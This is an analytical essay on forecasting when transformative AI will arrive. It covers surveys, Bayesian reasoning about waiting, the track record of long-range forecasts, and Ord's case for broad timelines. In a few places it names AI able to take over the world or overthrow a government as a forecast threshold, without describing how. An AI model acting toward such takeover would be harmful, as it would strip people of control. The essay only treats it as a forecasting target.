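Other surveys from the same period gave much earlier dates. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, points out that researchers who were asked directly when human-level AI would arrive said thirty or forty years. AI Impacts then put Hanson's question to a larger group in 2016. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates both sets of answers at a steady pace, with these results:

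| Who answered | Median wait, counted from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Hanson's sample, about 15 people | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field (8 people) | 142 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field (38 people) | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years in the field (69 people) | 24 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone (107 people) | 36 years |

The veterans may have been right to be less impressed, or the newcomers may have entered the field when progress was faster. Two thirds of the 2016 respondents thought progress in their field was accelerating.

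Acceleration can account for most of the disagreement. Suppose researchers covered 5% of the distance in twenty years. At a constant pace, the remaining 95% would take 380 years. If the pace had been doubling every ten years and continued to do so, it would take 39 years, or 68 if the pace doubled every twenty. Grace suggests that some of Hanson's experts may have expected steady exponential growth without thinking of it as acceleration. She also considers simpler explanations. The sample was small, the answers happened to match the questioner's own views, and perhaps nobody can answer either question meaningfully.

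There was already some evidence that progress was accelerating. The experts Hanson asked in 2012 saw no acceleration, but in 2015 David Kelley said that progress in data analysis had begun to accelerate in the previous two or three years. In 2016 Henry Kautz and Legault saw acceleration in the previous five years of language research and robotics. Others still reported a slowdown. Steady extrapolation failed most clearly for language. Cardie's answer implied that human-level ability was about 80 years away, but within about a decade language models could converse, translate and write essays.

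### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that there will be no fire alarm for general AI. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky says smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but an alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

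Yudkowsky predicted that nothing short of general AI itself would bring that kind of agreement. He also thinks "fifty years" often just means that the speaker doesn't see how to do it, which feels the same two years beforehand as it does fifty years beforehand. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first reactor. People outside the leading project know even less than those working on it.

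Experts may also judge how hard general AI is to build by the tools they have now. In 2017, Yudkowsky estimated that one computer science graduate could do in a week almost anything the whole neural-network field could do five years earlier. At a conference, he asked a panel of famous researchers to name the least impressive thing that AI certainly could not do within two years. Most of them thought general AI was very far off, but after a silence only two answered, tentatively. One prediction was that AI would not reach 80% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The best scores then were 50–60%, and within months a new method reached about 70%.

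He also considered milestones weak evidence, because the first impressive tasks AI masters tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess without general intelligence. Someone would need to watch many civilisations develop general AI to find out how soon it follows a victory at Go.

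Wright and Fermi show that even the people best placed to see an invention coming can miss it. But Yudkowsky chose them because they were wrong, so their cases don't show how often this happens. To estimate a likelihood ratio, he would also need to count inventors who saw their success coming and experts who said "fifty years" and were right. Suppose experts say "fifty years" in 70% of cases when the invention is two years away and in 95% when it is fifty years away. If both dates were equally likely beforehand, hearing an expert say this would raise the probability of the later one only to 58%. So an expert's denial is weak evidence, but other evidence could still be strong.

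Nuclear physics also provides an example of a successful warning. In August 1939, the year of Fermi's doubts, Albert Einstein signed a letter drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that a chain reaction might be possible in the near future. Szilard and Fermi were working together and knew of the same experiments. Yudkowsky could reply that nobody in 1939 had a reliable way of knowing which of them to believe. That would support his prediction about agreement, but he would also be conceding that some people could already read the evidence correctly.

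### Ten years without an arrival

Each year that passes without a transition is evidence for the far hypothesis, even if no other observation can separate the two. Suppose that in any year before the transition arrives, its chance of arriving is 1/15 under the near hypothesis and 1/200 under the far one, so the average waits are 15 and 200 years. The chance that ten years pass without a transition is (14/15)¹⁰, or 50%, under the near hypothesis and (199/200)¹⁰, or 95%, under the far one. After those ten years, a forecaster who began at even odds should give the near hypothesis 0.50/(0.50 + 0.95), or about 35%.

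| Years without an arrival | Chance of this if near | Chance of this if far | Probability of the near hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 95% | 35% |
| 20 | 25% | 90% | 22% |
| 30 | 13% | 86% | 13% |
| 50 | 3% | 78% | 4% |

Waiting distinguishes the two hypotheses slowly. Each year without an arrival provides less than a tenth of a bit of evidence against the near hypothesis, and the odds against it take about 47 years to reach 20 to 1, which is about three times the average wait it predicts.

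A forecaster can also say "about 15 years" every year without making a mistake. If you roll a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, the expected number of further rolls is always 20, however many you have already made. Likewise, if the yearly chance of the transition is constant at 1/15, the expected wait stays at 15 years until the transition arrives. The forecaster should become less confident in the 1/15 figure as the years pass, but the forecast date would keep receding even if that figure were correct.

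The result is different for other versions of the near hypothesis. Under a version that puts the transition between 10 and 20 years from now, the first ten years are certain to pass without an arrival, while under the far hypothesis the probability of this is 95%. Ten years without an arrival would therefore slightly favour the near hypothesis, but another ten would refute it.

In the constant-hazard example, ten years without a transition favour the far hypothesis by a ratio of only 1.9. A single observation twice as probable under the near hypothesis would cancel that evidence.

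### The signs by December 2026

People who doubted an early date have said what they found missing. In April 2025, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* pointed out that leading models scored below 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that almost anyone can solve. It also cited poor progress in robotics and little clear effect on productivity. In November 2025, Bouchard asked in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* why language models, with access to most written knowledge, had not produced one correct new idea in any scientific or academic field.

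All of these signs should be more probable if the transition is near, and some have now appeared.

| Observation | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| AI solves new puzzles that people find easy | Yes, on ARC-AGI-2 |
| AI makes an important discovery | Yes, in mathematics |
| AI substantially speeds up AI research | Yes at Anthropic, by METR's estimate |
| AI clearly raises growth across the economy | No |
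| Robots do simple household tasks at human speed | Not yet |
| AI learns a new job as efficiently as a person | No |

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, reported a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The same month, about a year after Bouchard's challenge, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that this was one of a rapid series of AI proofs.

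Yudkowsky's point about Deep Blue applies to these results too. Computers can check proofs, so mathematics may have been easier for AI than people thought, as chess was. The acceleration at Anthropic is harder to dismiss this way, because it affects how quickly AI improves.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a forecaster would have given AI a 40% chance of speeding up a leading laboratory this much by 2026 if the transition were near, and an 8% chance if it were far. The ratio is 5, which would raise the probability that the transition is near from the 35% left after ten years without an arrival to 73%. If the economy's ordinary growth had a 90% chance under the near hypothesis and a 99% chance under the far one, including it would lower the result only to 71%. A more cautious forecaster might use a ratio of 2 for the speedup and end up at about 50%.

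The ratio is near 1 only if AI would speed up its own development this much almost as often when the transition is 200 years away as when it is 15 years away, which is hard to defend. When Hanson began his survey, it was reasonable to claim that no observation could distinguish the two cases, but that claim no longer holds.

Many forecasters have changed their dates accordingly. Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he forecasts it by 2030 at the latest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect an AI researcher better than the best humans in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. Christiano, who once gave transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040, now sees a one-in-three chance that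 AI able to overthrow the government will exist within a year, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026).

Even the more sceptical guest in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil, expects something close to the near hypothesis. His median forecast for full automation is 2040, about 14 years away. Helen Toner, a policy researcher cited in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, observed that a forecast of 10 to 20 years counted as short before ChatGPT.

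Many of the forecasters were reacting to the same METR report, so their changes of mind are not independent evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks they should have updated months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said, and worries that some are now overreacting. He warns that small changes in an estimated acceleration can move the date a lot. Many experts' timelines had recently lengthened. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Wiblin recalls recording a video about why, but the mood reversed before its release. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and praised them as "alien tools" two months later.

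Yudkowsky expected people to remain about as uncertain as they were in 2017 until very shortly before general AI arrived. He thought it might not become acceptable to say that general AI was ten years away until it was about to arrive. Serious researchers now publicly say it is one to four years away. If he was right, the transition is close. But he allowed that a panic might start for bad reasons unrelated to the real date. His prediction that experts would still disagree has held up well.

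### What if an ability is still missing?

People who still think the transition is decades away can accept all of these results. They think AI lacks some ability that general intelligence requires, and that nobody knows how hard that ability will be to find. *Views on when AGI comes* gives a median arrival date of around 2075, with a 3–10% chance in the first 10 to 15 years. Its author says they have almost no idea how much more understanding researchers need.

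The essay argues that people read too much into what language models write. A person who writes sensibly about a branch of mathematics can usually recognise the same ideas in an unfamiliar setting. We can't infer this as safely about a model that has learned from vastly more text than any person could read. When a model does something impressive, observers should conclude both that AI is more capable than they thought and that the task needs less general intelligence than they thought.

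Bouchard estimates that people learn the video game StarCraft II at least 2,500 times as efficiently as DeepMind's AlphaStar did. AlphaStar practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the level of the best players. Even someone who played for 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only about 23 years of practice. Many jobs offer far less data than AlphaStar used. For example, recordings of psychotherapy sessions and transcripts of private business negotiations are scarce.

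Bouchard concludes that general AI has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving by the end of 2032. The argument doesn't support so much confidence, because Bouchard also says that nobody knows when researchers will solve learning from video, one of the missing pieces, and allows that the knowledge needed to build general AI might come soon or might take much longer than a century. Not knowing how long the work will take is a reason to spread probability over many dates, including early ones.

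Patel's change of mind shows how someone can accept that an ability is missing and still expect an early date. In June 2025, an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) said the models fundamentally lacked continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job. In December, Patel (2025) argued in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that training models on one kind of checkable task after another would make little sense if a human-like learner were close. Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) still describes AI as worse than people at almost everything, able to solve famous mathematical problems but unable to do a video editor's work.

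Patel now expects AI to find the missing ability itself. AI research has many measures that a computer can check, such as pretraining loss or how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, so AI could become very good at this research without first being good at everything else. Kokotajlo likewise expects AI's inefficient learning to improve quickly once AI does all the research. On this view, not knowing how far away the missing ability is may not matter very much. If finding it would take 200 years at the old pace, it would take 20 years with research ten times as fast.

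That calculation works only if AI speeds up the right kind of research. *Views on when AGI comes* describes the bottleneck as a series of deep ideas, each depending on the last, so adding workers barely speeds it up. Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel answers, says that most of the difficulty lies in turning a vague goal into something a computer can measure. The known speedup is on well-specified tasks, and METR found models much weaker where the work calls for judgment. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that, within the next three years, a software feedback loop will bring about ten years of progress in six months, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

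If someone claims that AI lacks some ability but doesn't define it, almost no result can prove them wrong. *Views on when AGI comes* says that general AI would look substantially closer if AI produced new concepts as good as a human scientist's, and as often. Its author is reluctant to name an easier test because developers might pass it with a trick that misses the point. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* makes a similar complaint about the other side. It says that the theory of a very fast takeoff fits any present level of AI performance and that people were already using it before AlexNet.

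Video games could soon provide a fairer test. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, by 2027. The result would be much more informative if someone also recorded how long the AI had practised. Mastering an unfamiliar game in about as many hours as a person needs would be strong evidence against Bouchard's argument, but beating every game would not refute it if the AI still needed thousands of times as much practice.

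## How accurate are forecasts made decades ahead?

Most dates for the transition rest on judgment, so it would help to know how well people have judged distant events before. Muehlhauser (2019) studied this in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that uses such forecasts when making grants. Muehlhauser looked for large collections of systematically scored forecasts made at least ten years ahead, rather than the few famous successes or failures that people usually cite when arguing about long-range forecasting. A few such collections existed, and Muehlhauser commissioned another, but it was hard to learn much from any of them.

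Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a chess program would count, or a program that passes IQ tests but can do nothing else. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast gave the number of cities that would have more than a million people in 2000, but the researchers Muehlhauser commissioned found figures only for other years.

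Few forecasters said how confident they were, which makes their calibration hard to judge. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence, but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%. Forecasts also rarely come with a baseline, such as a simple extension of the trend, to show how hard the questions were. Fye and colleagues concluded in 2013 that long-range forecasts did worse than random guesses, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by how they modelled a random guess. Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate. Muehlhauser found no sign that the organisers of even the best-known exercises ever checked the results.

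### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had run better-designed studies, but when he published the main results in 2005, only a few of his ten-year forecasts had reached their target dates. He wrote that he saw no evidence that anyone could forecast geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, apart from obvious predictions and lucky hits. The 25-year results have since changed that conclusion slightly.

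In 1988, Tetlock asked 13 people to estimate the chance that each of 21 countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. A second round in 1997 had 34 forecasters, again covered 21 possible nuclear powers, and added 40 questions about borders and secession. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last ones came due in 2022. They counted forecasters as experts if they had worked or written on the subject.

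The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

| Subject and period | Experts | Non-experts | Always giving the base rate | Always forecasting no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
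| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The base-rate column has an unfair advantage because it uses the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Nuclear experts still did much better than the base rate over 10 and 25 years. On borders, both groups beat the baselines, but expertise made no difference.

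The nuclear experts distinguished between countries rather than predicting disaster everywhere. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers, chances of 71% to 75%, while non-experts gave them 51% to 54%. The experts were also better at ruling countries out, giving Taiwan a 1% chance compared with the non-experts' 7%. Their largest mistake was giving Iran a 52% chance.

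Expertise helped in forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not in forecasting border changes. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a reply to commentators by Tetlock's team, favours the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that experts have an advantage when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. A country needs certain technology and certain motives to build a bomb, and specialists can check for both. Borders change for too many different reasons for specialists to learn a reliable pattern.

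Forecasters also tended to raise their probabilities too little as the period grew. If the yearly risk is constant, a 20% chance within five years implies 36% within ten and 67% within 25. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave lower probabilities for the longer periods than this calculation implies. The nuclear experts came closest to the implied figures. Some forecasters may have expected the yearly risk to fall, but an AI timeline can easily contain the same mistake.

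The study is modestly encouraging about 25-year forecasts in general. Tetlock and his colleagues chose slow-moving subjects that gave forecasters a fair chance, and only three countries on the nuclear list changed status. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country, so more careful forecasts might be more accurate. The comparison is discouraging for AI, because there is an agreed list of what a nuclear bomb requires but none for general AI.

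### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, drawn from a database going back to 1950. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. A forecaster who picks a date in that range can claim to be working on something important with little risk of being proved wrong during their career.

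Armstrong and Sotala called this weak evidence of a bias. They were more troubled that non-experts showed the same pattern, with 13 of 33 predictions in the range. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They found no support for another popular theory, that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

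The failed predictions are weaker evidence against forecasters than they seem. By 2012, a 1970 forecast of AI in 20 years had failed, while one of AI in 60 years had not, so any list of failures will contain mostly forecasts of short waits. Armstrong's reading of the predictions also matters, because he took the midpoint when someone gave a range, so "within forty years" could become a forecast of 20.

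AI Impacts (2015) corrected errors in the database and recorded the date by which each person said AI was more likely than not. Forecasts made before and after 2000 still put AI about equally far ahead. This alone does not prove that the forecasters were careless, since a constant yearly chance of AI arriving would also keep moving the predicted date later. The forecaster's field made a larger difference. In forecasts made after 2000, the median date was 2033 among researchers working specifically on general AI and 2051 among other AI researchers. Surveys also tended to give dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, perhaps because people with surprising views are more eager to publish them.

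Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right. People predicting the arrival of AI get almost no feedback. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that takes steady work, which people can predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. Their example of the second kind was proving the Riemann hypothesis. They thought the problem's age suggested that a proof was probably not imminent, and one came 14 years later with AI's help.

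They concluded that everyone should be much less certain about AI timelines, not that AI is further away. The median date in their data was 2030, which no longer looks early in December 2026.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants were either experts in one of these fields or superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

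Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to what actually happened, including results on the benchmarks MATH (math competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio in the experts' favour |
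|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four results would favour the domain experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but all four depended on how fast language models improved, so one wrong assumption could explain every miss. The domain experts' figure for the Olympiad was also close to the 8% Christiano gave in the bet he lost.

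The domain experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air that year was 60 times the actual amount, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore be due partly to optimism about technology as well as to knowledge.

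The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were less accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or slow trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but it did not clearly beat extending the current trend.

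*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than the other participants about the long run, especially about AI. The participants had four months to persuade one another, but neither group changed the other's views much.

### Every task or every occupation

The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do the same for every occupation.

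| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers' median dates for the two are 69 years apart, perhaps because "occupation" made people think of whole jobs, with responsibilities that a list of tasks leaves out. Either date, quoted alone, mostly reflects which question was asked.

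The format of the answer can matter even more for small probabilities. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people who answered in percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. A researcher at the institute regards this as a problem of measuring very low probabilities, separate from the ordinary effects of wording. The problem is less severe for timeline forecasts, except those about the next year or two.

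### What the 2026 panel forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys more than 300 experts and about 60 superforecasters, who make up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's survey on AGI, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than 50% of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming it happens.

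To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to meet two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs at most five times as much as the human labour it replaces.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

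The experts therefore do not think AGI is 50% likely by 2050. A single person who held these median views would put the chance of agreement at 20% by 2039 (80% of 25%), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, passing 50% in about 2057. Medians from a group do not combine exactly like this, but the gap of about seven years shows how much the condition matters.

These dates could also be later than those for transformative AI as this field usually understands it. A system would not count if it was too expensive or if a company kept it for its own research, however capable it was. Panelists might also take years to agree. The definition itself is somewhat uncertain, because a footnote to the institute's post uses a different standard, a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The survey also closed months before METR's report on Anthropic, which led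 many forecasters to move their dates earlier.

Superforecasters now expect AGI much sooner than they did in 2022. In that year's tournament, they gave it a 21% chance of arriving by 2050, while the panel's answers imply a chance of about 40% by 2047. The two groups answered different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

### A criticism of the panel's questions

In November 2025, a critic objected to a question from the panel's first wave. The question offered only three scenarios for the end of 2030, based on slow, moderate or rapid progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots in some homes could make coffee and load a dishwasher. The critic thought this was far too ambitious for the slowest option and worried that it would push people toward higher forecasts.

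A researcher at the institute replied that the question asked which scenario would match best, so people who expected even less progress could still choose the slow scenario. Some panelists had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Adding scenarios would also have made the survey longer, which can lower the quality of answers. But the researcher agreed that the institute should mention "best matching" when it reported the results.

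The critic then noticed a more basic problem. The survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, but the institute had reported the answers as probabilities. If one person is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose slow progress, and another is 99% sure of the same thing, both would answer 30%, so nobody can recover their probabilities from that answer. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

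The institute at first defended its statement that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance, but by early December it had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this mistake by asking for a probability directly, though the outcome still depends on what the panelists believe.

### From short range to long range

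The short-range AI forecasts that can already be checked have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that the expert panel did worse in late 2025, when AI beat most members' near-term expectations.

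The panel also underestimated the pace of AI progress in mathematics. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, or about 6% a year if the chance is the same each year. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, came the following year. These misses give reason to suspect that the panel's date for AGI is also too late, but only if general AI depends mainly on the abilities that have been improving fastest.

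A good short-range record shows that someone can extend trends and attach sensible probabilities to the results, but it may not help in choosing between long-range forecasts. Christiano's and Yudkowsky's near-term forecasts were too similar for accuracy to distinguish between their views. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so choosing the most accurate participants would not have settled the disagreement. This does not show that short-range skill is useless over longer periods, because nobody knows yet whose long-term estimates are right.

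In 1997, nuclear experts surveyed by Tetlock gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while non-experts gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. But the two groups gave almost the same probability for the next 100 years, 40% and 42%, so the experts' better record gives no reason to revise the long-range figure. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated that the experts would have scored worse than the non-experts if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007.

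Forecasters who underestimate the chance of a rare event often score better until it happens. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 1% chance every year and another gives it 10%. After ten years without AGI, their Brier scores, where lower is better, total 0.001 and 0.1, so the first forecaster is far ahead. If AGI arrives in the eleventh year, the totals become 0.98 and 0.91, and the second forecaster is ahead.

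More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, which will show whether people who forecast well over three years also forecast well over eight. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

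## How should forecasters state, revise and use such a date?

No track record yet shows whose long-range AI forecasts deserve the most trust. In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord therefore recommends that people stop trying to pick the best forecaster and instead plan for a wide range of dates. He calls this having "broad timelines" rather than short or long ones.

### Ord's case for a wide range

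Well-informed people still disagree by decades. Early in 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ord contrasts this with Erdil's median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who holds a narrow range around either date must think that equally well-informed people on the other side are very unlikely to be right. But Ord argues that when equals disagree, the other person sees things more clearly about half the time. The people who disagree also come from many fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all their evidence.

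The argument is weaker when the forecasters are not equals. Someone who has studied a company's private data has reason to give outsiders' forecasts less weight, but seldom has reason to ignore them.

Ord also observes that people known for expecting AI early are often unsure of the date. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but all three curves peaked early, had a long tail of later dates, and overlapped a good deal. Here is Kokotajlo's more recent forecast beside Ord's.

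| | Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Ord, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI able to take over the world and doubling the pace of science |
| Median | 2030 | 2038 |
| 80% interval | 2027 to after 2050 | 3 to 100 years away |

Ord told Wiblin in July that his median was still 2038, but that was before METR's report on Anthropic. Kokotajlo's forecast has moved much earlier. The version Ord used gave AI that matches top experts a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029. In November, Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so the two figures are not exactly comparable.

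Kokotajlo's range for some milestones has also become narrow. In August, Lifland and colleagues forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

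Kokotajlo's 80% interval is little more than three years wide, so Ord's point about early forecasters no longer applies to him. But the three men built the same model and looked at the same evidence, yet the late ends of their ranges are 40 years apart, which supports Ord's argument from disagreement.

A date is also of little use unless people know what event it marks. Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers on the plain can sensibly plan for the cloud, but once they reach the mist they may disagree about whether they are inside it. A reader objected that Ord's examples of the threshold differ widely. They include AI that could take over the world, AI that makes half of all people permanently unemployable, and a doubling of the rate of technological progress. People might argue for years about whether any of these had happened.

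Ord answered that he wants to know the deadline for work such as making AI safe. If he forecast something measurable, like AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, he would still have to work out how that milestone relates to the deadline. The date might also depend on the last 1% of those jobs, which may stay with humans for legal or personal reasons. Ord's vaguer event is closer to what planners need, though a measurable one is better for scoring forecasters.

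### What a single year leaves out

Most AI timelines have a long tail only on the late side, because AI could arrive very late but not in the past. In the forecast Ord took from Kokotajlo, the most likely year was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was 27%. The median was four years away. Ord thinks nearly everyone would understand "four years" as three to five, and would miss the 10% chance of arrival within one year and the 10% chance of a wait longer than 25. He would rather a policymaker concluded that AI could arrive any time from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one in five chance that it falls outside that range.

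Kokotajlo's forecast gave 28% to the current presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to all later ones. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have had a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

Two people with the same forecast can also seem to disagree if each states only part of it. Ord, for example, believes both that AI could transform the world within a few years and that it is more likely to take ten or twenty.

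A forecast can become known by a year earlier than its forecasters' medians, as *AI 2027* did. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story of AI's progress from 2025 to superintelligence. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By the time it came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The group kept the dates because 2027 was still the most likely single year and changing a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work. At the launch, a co-author described the story in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about 80% of the possibilities were slower.

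Many readers took it as a firm prediction. When the group published a new model nine months later, newspapers reported that the date had slipped. The Irish Examiner wrote in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s rather than in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave his own median for this as late 2029. The group complained in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that reporters had compared the old most likely year with a new figure of a different kind, and had credited Kokotajlo with results that used Lifland's settings.

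The size of the apparent delay depended greatly on which figures were compared. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts moved by one year, from 2027 to 2028. His median moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. Comparing the old most likely year with the new median gives a delay of about three and a half years.

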